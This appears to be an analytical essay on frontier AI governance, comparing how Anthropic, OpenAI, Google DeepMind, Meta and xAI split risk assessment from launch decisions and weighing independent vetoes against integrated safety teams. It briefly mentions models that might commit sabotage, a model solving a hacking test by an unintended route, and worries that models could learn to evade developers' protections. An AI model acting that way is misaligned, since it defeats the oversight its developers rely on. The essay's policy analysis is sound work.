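# Separating risk assessment from launch authority in frontier AI development

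## Who assesses a model's risks and who decides to release it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before a release, its staff usually test how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against its operators' wishes. Someone writes up the results, and someone else, or sometimes the same person, decides whether to release the model. Most of these people work for the developer and many own shares in it. The executives who make the decision are also responsible for revenue.

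Banks, space agencies and aircraft regulators have each tried to separate assessing a risk from deciding whether to take it. Whether AI developers should do the same depends on how independent the assessors are and on who holds launch authority, the power to approve, delay or refuse a release. An assessor can be fully independent and still have no say in the launch. In the strongest form of separation, independent assessors can veto a launch, and the executives in charge of the product cannot override the veto alone.

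Outsiders know about these arrangements mostly from safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

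### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure for the Claude models. The policy is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Its central document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses every model it has released and the riskiest models it uses only internally. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, with redactions.

After a new model finishes training, subject-matter experts on Anthropic's staff test it, sometimes alongside outside testers. They assess at least four dangers: that the model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, help well-funded teams make new ones, commit sabotage itself, or automate research, especially AI research. The same experts draft the report. Colleagues review the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually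 asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

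Sending the comments along is useful because board members can see what the company's own critics objected to. But the board and the Trust ordinarily receive these materials after the decision, and the policy includes no step for them to reverse it. The board can replace a chief executive, but that is a blunt way to stop a launch. The policy also has no clause covering a disagreement between the two signatories. The text can be read as requiring both to approve a release, which would give the RSO something close to a veto over the chief executive, or as letting the chief executive settle the matter, which would make the RSO only an adviser.

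Besides approving releases, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in doubtful cases, oversees the resources for carrying it out, checks major contracts against it and receives staff reports of breaches. An officer who approves a release is poorly placed to hear a complaint about that approval, so Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. Complaints about the RSO can go to a board member, and the board receives quarterly updates on all such reports.

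Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each release, which affects how much the board sees of any single launch. If a model released between reports is significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has already analysed in public, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis. The steps above, including the collected criticism and the notice to the board and the Trust, apply to the Risk Report. For a launch between reports, the policy provides for the RSO's approval, and regular briefings keep the Trust informed.

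Outside reviewers become involved later still. Anthropic must commission a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Trust the power to request a review and the right to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have ordinarily decided by then. Anthropic says it aims to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

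### When rivals pose the same danger

The chief executive and the RSO cannot approve a Risk Report by themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer adds to the risk its competitors already impose.

If three rivals already sold models that would give an attacker similar help, a fourth model might raise the annual chance of a catastrophe only from, say, 2% to 2.1%. The total risk would be alarming, but the fourth developer could argue that holding back would achieve little because its model adds so little to that risk. When an argument of this kind plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic requires explicit approval of the Risk Report from both the board and the Trust. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out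 the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

This argument warrants the extra check because every developer can make it at once. If all four companies in the example reason this way, each finds its own contribution small and none of them reduces the 2%. Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers fear such provisions could lead developers to lower their standards together. Anthropic counters that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Both points can be true, which is a reason to have someone other than the product's own management weigh them.

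The trigger is the weak spot because it depends on whether marginal risk plays a "major role", and the policy assigns judgement calls about its own interpretation to the RSO. The RSO can therefore decide whether anything beyond their own signature and the chief executive's is required.

Anthropic now relies more on the judgement of the two people who sign off on a release, and less on a fixed rule. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before the next capability level, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That version also created the post of RSO. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic still commits to delay as needed when it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that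 level have protections it has yet to match.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has a standing committee between the people who assess a model's risks and the executives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets two thresholds for each kind of capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

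OpenAI staff write two reports about a model. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers the protections and the evidence that they work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports, estimates the remaining risk and advises management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Management approves or rejects the SAG's recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, oversees the decision.

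Under the decision rules that Stelling and colleagues quote from the framework, management is responsible for all final decisions, including the acceptance of leftover risk, and can decide without the SAG's participation. The SSC can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's framework therefore gives a body above management written power to reverse its decisions, which Anthropic's policy does not. But reversal comes after management has decided, and a launch does not wait for the SSC's consent, so the SSC has to learn of a problem and act on it.

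The framework dates from April 2025 and is still in force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and called the older one "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document leaves the SAG in its advisory role and gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight for European purposes. The SAG, several department heads and the executives may propose amendments to it, the legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight". By contrast, Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

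OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) mentions a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. It says the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas in 2025 the company wrote that the SAG reviews both reports. The new wording could just be a drafting choice, or the SAG could now review only some cases.

Zico Kolter chairs the SSC, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has evaluated frontier models for the US government. The committee's remit covers all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. The committee and the board had earlier reviewed the safety assessment for the release of the o1 model, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

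The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, the central unit that tested for catastrophic risks, and moved senior members into other teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Jain also gave the public explanation when OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The two accounts differ on whether the assessors still form their own unit, but in both, the assessors remain under company management.

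### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large developers have written down much less. The description below is Stelling and colleagues' reading of the frameworks current in 2025.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils involved in governance: one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, one for responsibility and safety, and one for trust and compliance. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body reviews a model, let alone who sits on it.

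At Meta, a leadership team takes part in the decision, and the framework has fairly clear criteria for when a model may proceed. Meta also commits to stopping development if its protections fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already makes the scenario possible, Meta's model may never meet that threshold. Meta's definition of danger therefore includes the comparison with competitors that needs two extra approvals at Anthropic.

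xAI's framework is vaguest about how decisions happen. The company writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable", and Stelling and colleagues give it 0% for structured reporting of risks to senior management and the board. It does better on protection for whistleblowers, with 75%.

The table compares the five. "None identified" means that Stelling and colleagues name no particular person or body for that role.

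| Developer | Assessor | Adviser | Decider | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal subject-matter experts | Colleagues who comment on the draft, and usually trusted outsiders; no standing committee | Chief executive and RSO | None stated in the ordinary case; board and Trust must approve when marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Staff who compile the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | SAG | Management, which can act without the SAG | SSC can review; board can reverse |
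| Google DeepMind | None identified | Unnamed "appropriate governance function" | None identified | None identified |
| Meta | Internal threat modelling, with outside experts "where relevant" | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | None identified |
| xAI | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |

A blank in the table means only that the company's public document does not cover that item. Google DeepMind, for example, may well have a committee that debates every release. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a procedure it has not described, and they would not notice if it dropped an undocumented committee.

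### Three lines, and what independence consists of

Large companies in other industries often divide these roles using the three lines model. The first line is the people who take the risks, which in an AI company means the teams that build and sell the model and the executives above them. The second line is the risk staff, who assess and report risks and challenge the first line but don't run the business. The third line is the internal auditors, who report to the board on whether the first two lines are doing their work and don't manage risks themselves. For a model launch, the first line would propose a date, the second would examine the test results and object if they seemed inadequate, and the third would check some months later whether the tests took place as described and whether any objections reached the people who decided.

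None of the five developers fits the scheme neatly. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's RSO belongs to the first line or the second, and the current policy gives the RSO both first-line work (approving deployments) and second-line work (overseeing compliance). OpenAI's SAG resembles a second line, except that its members are company leaders, who may also have first-line jobs. The third line hardly exists, though Anthropic does commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Because the check covers only procedure, the reviewer could confirm that the experts delivered a report and the right people signed it without having to judge whether the report was correct.

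Assessors' independence depends on more than their place on the organisation chart. The reporting line determines who can tell them to rewrite a conclusion. Pay matters because assessors with shares gain when a popular model ships. Their job security depends on who can dismiss them and on what grounds. Whoever controls the budget decides how many testers, how much computing time and how many weeks they get. Access means seeing the model itself, the raw results and the internal arguments, not only a summary. Authority is the effect their judgement has by itself, which can range from a memo that executives may ignore to a veto.

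Anthropic's outside reviewers are largely free from financial pressure but have no authority over the launch. Under Anthropic's rules, neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individuals doing the review, nor anyone above them in their reporting chain may have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers see the report with only legal redactions and can publish anything that isn't confidential. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has authority over the launch, has access, and helps allocate resources. But the policy has no rule about the RSO's shares or pay, and it doesn't protect the RSO from dismissal by the chief executive, whose launches the RSO has to approve.

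OpenAI's SSC has authority and can require information, but management and the SAG produce most of the information it would act on. Christiano sits on the SSC and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he has access to that board but no authority on it. Describing any of these people simply as "independent" or "not independent" obscures what they can and cannot do.

### How the twelve frameworks score

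To quantify such differences, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scale runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One researcher did the initial scoring for how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another did it for governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance count equally.

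Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Because the criteria are deliberately demanding, the gap between current practice and the best provisions any company in the industry has written is more informative than the low totals. On governance, the median company scored 20%, and a company that copied the best provision on each criterion would have scored 75%.

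The scores measure companies' published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. The study also has a small independence problem, which its authors disclose. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, and G42 then came second on governance with 38%. Some figures also differ by a few points between the text and the tables, so a gap of that size between two companies means little.

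Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a dedicated executive-level risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for the RSO, and G42 and Cohere scored 25% each for partial equivalents. Anthropic's score reflects the post's existence and duties, but it doesn't show that the holder is independent, since the researchers could not determine which line the RSO belongs to. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which predates the rewrite that introduced Risk Reports and the extra approvals for marginal risk. The RSO approved deployments under both versions.

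Scores for internal audit were little better. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0%. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general corporate governance, which includes independent internal audit. It is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only paperwork. Anthropic scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% each. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of AI's dangers, but checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and passed on the results is ordinary audit work. The low scores are therefore hard to attribute to the novelty of AI.

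The study does not separately score who holds a veto. The nearest criterion is whether a framework has a defined protocol for deciding to go ahead or stop. Nine of the twelve companies scored 50% or more on it, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at 75% and xAI at 10%. Yet Stelling and colleagues also conclude that for most companies it is unclear who has the final decision or a right of veto. Both findings can hold if a framework describes the normal route to a decision but not who prevails when an assessor objects. The scores for challenge functions, meaning people whose job is to push back on management, are consistent with this. Seven companies scored 10% or less, and the top score was 50%, which OpenAI shared for the SAG, the committee its management can bypass.

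## The case for keeping risk assessors inside the teams that ship models

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under the same executive as research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Mark Chen said that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, with an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches (Jackson Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

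An integrated safety team reports through the same management as the teams that develop and release models. If safety staff's main job is to make a model safer during training, they need to work closely with the people training it. Anyone who thinks their job is to block bad launches will probably see OpenAI's change as a demotion.

Much of the case for integration appears in Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite that produced version 3.0. The post, which gives his own views rather than the company's, argues for flexible policies over binding promises. Most of its reasoning also applies to the question of who should employ the assessors, though it doesn't address that directly. Karnofsky wants the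 "most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", because he thinks safety measures that burden a company heavily and achieve little discredit safety work.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, defends a similar position. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that his team has an advisory role and can't overrule Google's chief executive. He rejected the assumption that safety staff are the company's adversaries and need a veto. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells Anca Dragan, a former head of safety who now co-leads the later stages of training for the Gemini models. If she agrees, she advises the next level up against launching.

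Neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic thinks companies should be left to police themselves. Karnofsky accepts that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that third-party oversight of all relevant developers would probably be the best arrangement. They mainly argue about how one company should organise itself while no regulator holds its rivals to the same standard.

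### Knowing what to test

A test score can mislead someone who doesn't know the test well. When Google DeepMind measured the hacking skills of Gemini 3 Pro, the model completed one challenge by an easier route than the designers intended. Specialists studied the attempt, decided that the model could probably have managed the harder route too, and counted it as a success, for a total of 11 out of 12. In other cases, Shah said, the staff might drop such a challenge from the count.

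Ideas about good practice also change quickly. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to train models on papers about AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, hoping the models would then be better at helping with that research. By late 2025, Shah said, opinion had roughly reversed. Researchers worried that a model could learn from such papers how to play a malicious AI or evade the protections its developers were planning. An inspector with a checklist from 2023 might have penalised a company for leaving those papers out.

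Allan Dafoe informally advised Google DeepMind's leaders while at the research organisation GovAI, and then joined the company. He told 80,000 Hours that being inside lets him understand the decisions better and advise many more of the people who make them. Secrecy is another obstacle for outsiders. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons produces dangerous information, and Shah suspects that many external evaluators could not protect it as well as Google does.

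The argument depends on the assumption that people must join the team to acquire this knowledge. But an outsider who spent months with the model, its developers and the raw results might learn nearly as much. If such outsiders regularly found serious flaws that the company's own assessors had missed, daily contact would matter less than Shah and Dafoe suppose. It might even do harm by making staff too comfortable with their own methods.

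Expert judgement is also hard to check from outside. Google DeepMind relied on a second hacking test to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was below its danger threshold, but its report gave no figures for that test. Shah explained that the test was still changing, so the figures would not have been comparable with later ones. That is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether the test supported the conclusion.

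### Changing the model before it is finished

Shah estimates that a model such as Gemini has to meet about a hundred requirements, including following instructions, running fast, speaking several languages and behaving safely. A change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. An assessor who first sees the model when it is finished can approve, delay or reject it, or ask for filters around it. Filters are easier to change than the model, but they can't fix every problem. An assessor who is present during training can ask the team to change how the model is trained.

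Shah says his team now needs ideas less than it needs people who can get an obvious improvement into the product without breaking something else. Wiblin, who interviewed him, quotes his view that company safety teams are probably the biggest technical influence on how safe AI systems are in practice.

Karnofsky describes how Anthropic worked to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build screening software into the systems that serve customers, and keep it cheap and up to date. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the software had blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure partner companies offering the models ran the same checks. The RSO met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work. An outside inspector could have demanded the result but would have struggled to organise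 the work needed to achieve it. Karnofsky isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort, but he believes Anthropic would not have reached it without something like its policy.

A check at release also comes late for some dangers. Shah thinks a model with harmful goals could more easily cause trouble inside the company, where staff give it permissions, than outside. He also worries that requiring every test to finish before launch gives staff a strong incentive to make the tests quick. He would rather set a warning threshold well below the dangerous level, so that if last month's model was under the threshold, the new one is unlikely to have reached that level. This works for capabilities, which he expects to grow fairly smoothly, but the margin has to be wider if progress speeds up. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, because small changes in training can alter it a lot.

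Early influence is most valuable if the builders still listen when a safety change requires a large sacrifice. Shah's advice gives some reason to doubt that they will. He suggests that people who want a company to make a change should treat it as apathetic, say exactly what it needs to do, and explain why the change won't hurt its other requirements. That should work well for improvements that require little sacrifice. A record of what safety staff asked for, what the company would have had to give up for each request, and whether it agreed would show how far their influence extends. If the company mostly declined the requests that required large sacrifices, early influence could not replace a power to stop the launch. A company could have both, but preferably with different people responsible for each, so that no one who helped design the safeguards has to judge their own work.

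### Weighing risk against benefit

Refusing to release a model also has downsides. Customers lose a useful product, and the company may lose money, some of which it would have spent on safety research. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The specialists who measured the risks haven't studied the benefits. If one executive weighs both and answers for the decision, the board knows whom to hold responsible. But when a risk officer can block a launch that a product chief wants, each can blame the other for the outcome.

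Anthropic counts its position at the frontier as a benefit because it allows safety research on the strongest models. Karnofsky adds a political reason to stay there. He thinks that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and that a company that has dropped out has less influence. In the political climate of February 2026, he expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He accepts that such a pause might be right one day, but he opposes promising one in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify the right circumstances.

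Making one executive accountable works only if that executive gives full weight to harm that falls on other people. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn $10 billion from a launch that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion. The launch looks profitable to them, and making the executive accountable to them doesn't change that.

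Executives can also use the frontier argument to justify every launch. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one reader objected that caution isn't a permanent trait of a company. A careful developer that keeps up with a careless one by moving just as fast is no longer careful. The argument would be weaker if executives almost never found a risk large enough to outweigh staying ahead, or if researchers could have done most of the safety work on older models. OpenAI has held back at least once without an independent veto, when it decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

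### The incentive to refuse

People will ask who approved a launch that ends in disaster, but few will ever find out that a refusal was unnecessary. Risk officials whom a company judges only on the harm they prevent therefore have reason to refuse when in doubt, and doubt about frontier models can last a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Throughout that period, an official who required proof of safety to approve a model would have refused, while one who required proof of danger to refuse it would have approved.

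Karnofsky thinks excessive demands can make a company less safe. They take up the time of the staff who care most about safety, and they can turn the rest of the company against safety work in general. People who find a rule unreasonable also tend to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose. He worries that Anthropic's earlier policy led it to focus on a few prominent measures against model theft and to neglect more ordinary security.

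He also describes how a rule that can force a pause may distort the assessment itself. Under the earlier policy, he thought, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed the next danger thresholds, because there was no plausible way to build the required protections in time. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. GovAI lists this incentive among the company's reasons for the rewrite. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier now that a Risk Report only has to describe the risk and doesn't trigger a pause. A veto could bring the problem back, because everyone who wanted the launch would have a reason to pressure the assessor.

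An assessor whose pay, promotion and friendships all depend on colleagues who want to launch will feel that pressure strongly, but one whom those colleagues can't reward or dismiss should feel it less. Karnofsky's experience is therefore a reason either to reduce the consequences of a finding or to protect the person who makes it. Anthropic mainly reduced the consequences, though it is also working towards outside review.

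The worry about excessive refusals depends on risk assessors getting no credit for approving good models. A company could change that by reviewing refusals as well as approvals. The worry would also be weaker if officials with a veto rarely used it, or usually withdrew their objections once the protections improved. Executives who gain from launches have the opposite incentive, to approve too many.

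### Staff who joined because they were worried

Karnofsky doesn't think anyone understands AI risk well enough to write rules that would make an indifferent company behave well. He relies more on "truly bought-in employees", who do good work in the spirit of a policy and so pressure other companies to match the visible results. Someone who joined an AI company out of fear of what AI might do could well look harder for problems than an inspector who is there for the salary. Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a version with few redactions with everyone who has regular clearance, which gives staff a chance to catch misleading claims.

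The argument depends on these employees staying, remaining concerned and having some influence. By August 2026, several people who had led this kind of work at OpenAI had left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. People leave jobs for many reasons, and those who replaced these leaders may be just as worried about AI. The departures would damage the argument more if people tended to leave after losing disputes over launches, and if their replacements objected less.

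Recruitment also narrows the range of opinion. People who think nobody should build frontier models mostly don't apply to companies that build them. Those who do apply are more likely to believe that a careful company does good by staying ahead, and an assessor may need to question that belief in a close case.

Karnofsky thinks that even with Anthropic's concerned employees, protections against misuse would have been weak without a stated company goal, because some teams would have made them a priority and others would not. He expects a safety policy to have little effect at a company with fewer worried employees, although outside pressure might lead such a company to hire more of them.

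### Closeness to the work and a stake in its success

None of these arguments requires assessors to own shares in the company. Assessors need time with the model and its builders to know what to test, and their colleagues' trust to influence training. A person who joined out of concern about AI would presumably still be concerned if paid entirely in cash. An assessor without shares might earn far less than the engineers they work with, but the company could make up the difference with pay that doesn't depend on launches.

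In the LessWrong discussion, another reader complained that few people had mentioned money. The reader expected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to become a billionaire when the company went public, and Karnofsky to become one through marriage. That prospect is a good reason to want a second opinion from someone who won't profit, though it doesn't refute anything Karnofsky wrote. Karnofsky says that outside reviewers would be credible partly because they lack "the problematic incentives we have".

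Shah wants outside evaluators who are close to the work and have no stake in it. They would spend a long time learning how a company operates, without the biases that affect its employees, and publish what they found. When Wiblin compared this to the central bank specialists who are in constant contact with the banks they oversee, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he would want.

Such people may be hard to find, because working closely with a company creates ties other than shares. Anthropic won't use reviewers who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with its staff, and it avoids organisations that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Karnofsky notes that many employees move in the same social circles as outside safety researchers and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Anthropic's restrictions cover only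 outside reviewers, so the policy doesn't stop the internal experts who draft the Risk Report from holding shares, though they could do the same work without owning any.

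## The case for an independent risk function that can stop a launch

Paying assessors in cash rather than shares would remove one of their reasons to favour a launch, but their manager might still have a release date to meet, and the executives who read the assessment might still own shares. Supporters of a separate risk function therefore also want assessors to report to someone outside the teams that build and sell the model, and want a launch to require the assessors' consent.

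### From doubtful evidence to a need for consent

Honest people can interpret the same test results differently. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task nine times and almost completes it on the tenth attempt. Someone has to decide whether the near miss counts, whether to spend another week looking for better prompts, and whether the result belongs in the summary or an appendix. A tester who gains from the launch will tend to settle these questions in favour of launching, perhaps without noticing. A few small choices like these can move a model's assessed risk below a danger threshold.

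The finding then passes through several managers before it reaches the person who decides. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that people at every level have an incentive to report good news, so senior executives may see only a small fraction of the information they need. If testers have 20 serious doubts and managers at each of three levels pass on 70% of what they hear, only about seven doubts reach the chief executive, even though no single manager has hidden much.

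Independent assessors with direct access to the chief executive could fix much of this, but the chief executive could still read their warning and launch anyway. A delay costs the company revenue right away, whereas ignoring a warning has no consequences unless the danger turns out to be real. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar point from research on regulation: a warning has little force if the recipient knows that an order will never follow.

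The claims that interests colour judgement and that summaries lose bad news support having independent assessors, but not giving them a veto. The case for a veto also depends on well-informed executives still launching too often. If they usually waited once they had an accurate warning, independent advice would be enough. One reason to expect them to launch too often is that a company's owners can lose only a limited amount, however much harm a launch causes.

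### How much power the existing proposals grant

Two proposals that borrow from banks and other regulated industries keep risk staff as advisers. One of them, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), makes the managers who develop a model, up to the chief technology or scientific officer, responsible for its risks. These managers are the first line. In the second line, a chief risk officer supports, monitors and challenges them, and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett separates the two lines by decision power, placing lawyers in the second if they only advise and in the first if they are responsible for compliance. A risk officer with a veto would fit this scheme badly. Schuett concedes that no high-quality study has tested whether the three lines model reduces risk, although 75% of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey said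 their organisations followed it.

The framework by Campos and colleagues, published by SaferAI, would give each risk an owner, a senior manager personally responsible for it. A chief risk officer would run the process and challenge the owners without making risk decisions. A central team would support the officer, the board would oversee management, and auditors would check the whole system. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that had set up such a central team.

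In SaferAI's framework, a rule determines when development must stop. The developer sets pairs of thresholds in advance, one for the model's capabilities and one for the protections those capabilities require. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company can't reach that level, it must pause development. This leaves executives little room to argue if everyone agrees on the score, but someone has to settle any disagreement about it, and the risk officer has no authority to do so.

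*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes giving a board of experts, rather than the risk assessors, the power to stop development. In the paper's scenario, the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task, into a single project. A risk monitoring team would only estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, such as before training or before the first internal use. The technical teams would have to convince the board that continuing was safe, and the project could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Congress would give the board this authority by law.

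The monitoring team approves nothing, so nobody needs to pressure it for a signature, but anyone who wants to continue would still prefer a low estimate. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals, called for a clear distinction between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. It didn't recommend separate staff, because separation could hamper communication. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate staff, and suggests weekly meetings between the teams to reduce the communication problems.

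Critics of the first version of OpenAI's framework wanted safety staff to have a veto. Akash Wasil, in the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, proposed that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team each have one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, would have required the team, the advisory group, management and the board all to agree before a risky release. OpenAI kept the Safety Advisory Group as an adviser.

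Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each developer, with the same access as employees and the power to halt a short list of actions. The person who holds that power would not report to the chief executive.

### Advice, escalation, joint signature and veto

These proposals differ in what happens when an assessor objects, and also in what happens when the assessor simply hasn't finished.

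| Power | If the assessor objects | If the assessor hasn't finished | Who can let the launch go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Executives consider the objection | Launch can go ahead | Chief executive |
| Mandatory escalation | Launch waits for the board, up to a deadline | Launch can go ahead | Board, by simple majority, or executives if the board doesn't act in time |
| Joint signature | Launch stops | Launch waits | Chief executive and assessor together |
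| Veto | Launch stops | Depends on whether silence counts as consent | Assessor, or a body above management that lifts the veto |

If the board can lift a veto, it has the final say under both escalation and veto, but the default differs. When the board is busy or evenly split, the launch goes ahead under escalation but stays stopped under a veto until enough directors vote to lift it. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions, according to Stelling and colleagues, so the matter reaches the board whether or not an assessor objects.

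A joint signature can block a launch as firmly as a veto, but a co-signatory has to approve the whole decision, including the judgement that the benefits are worth the risk, and shares the blame if it goes wrong. Someone with a veto can stick to a narrower question, such as whether the evidence shows that the risk is within a limit the board has already set. A joint signature also offers less protection if the co-signatory works for the chief executive, who can replace them with someone more agreeable. On one reading of Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer is in this position.

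Giving a risk officer a veto can also change who gets the job. A reader who replied to Wasil pointed out that the comparison is between a person with a veto and a different person without one. A chief executive might appoint a sharp, stubborn adviser but choose someone milder for a post that can stop a launch. The company would then have an officer who can act on problems but seldom notices them. This is a good reason to have someone other than the chief executive make the appointment.

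### A workable design

A committee of directors with no management job would appoint the head of the risk function for a fixed term, perhaps five years. The chief executive could comment on candidates. Only the committee could dismiss the head, for causes it had listed in advance, and it would have to explain the dismissal to the full board in writing. As a quick test of independence, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

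Risk staff would be paid only in cash, with no bonuses tied to launches or revenue. The company would buy back the shares of anyone who transferred from another team. The head of the risk function would decide its staff's promotions. Every year, outside reviewers would examine a sample of both approvals and refusals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have these reviewers judge the reasoning behind each decision rather than its outcome. Officials judged by outcomes may protect their records by refusing difficult cases, as a surgeon might keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

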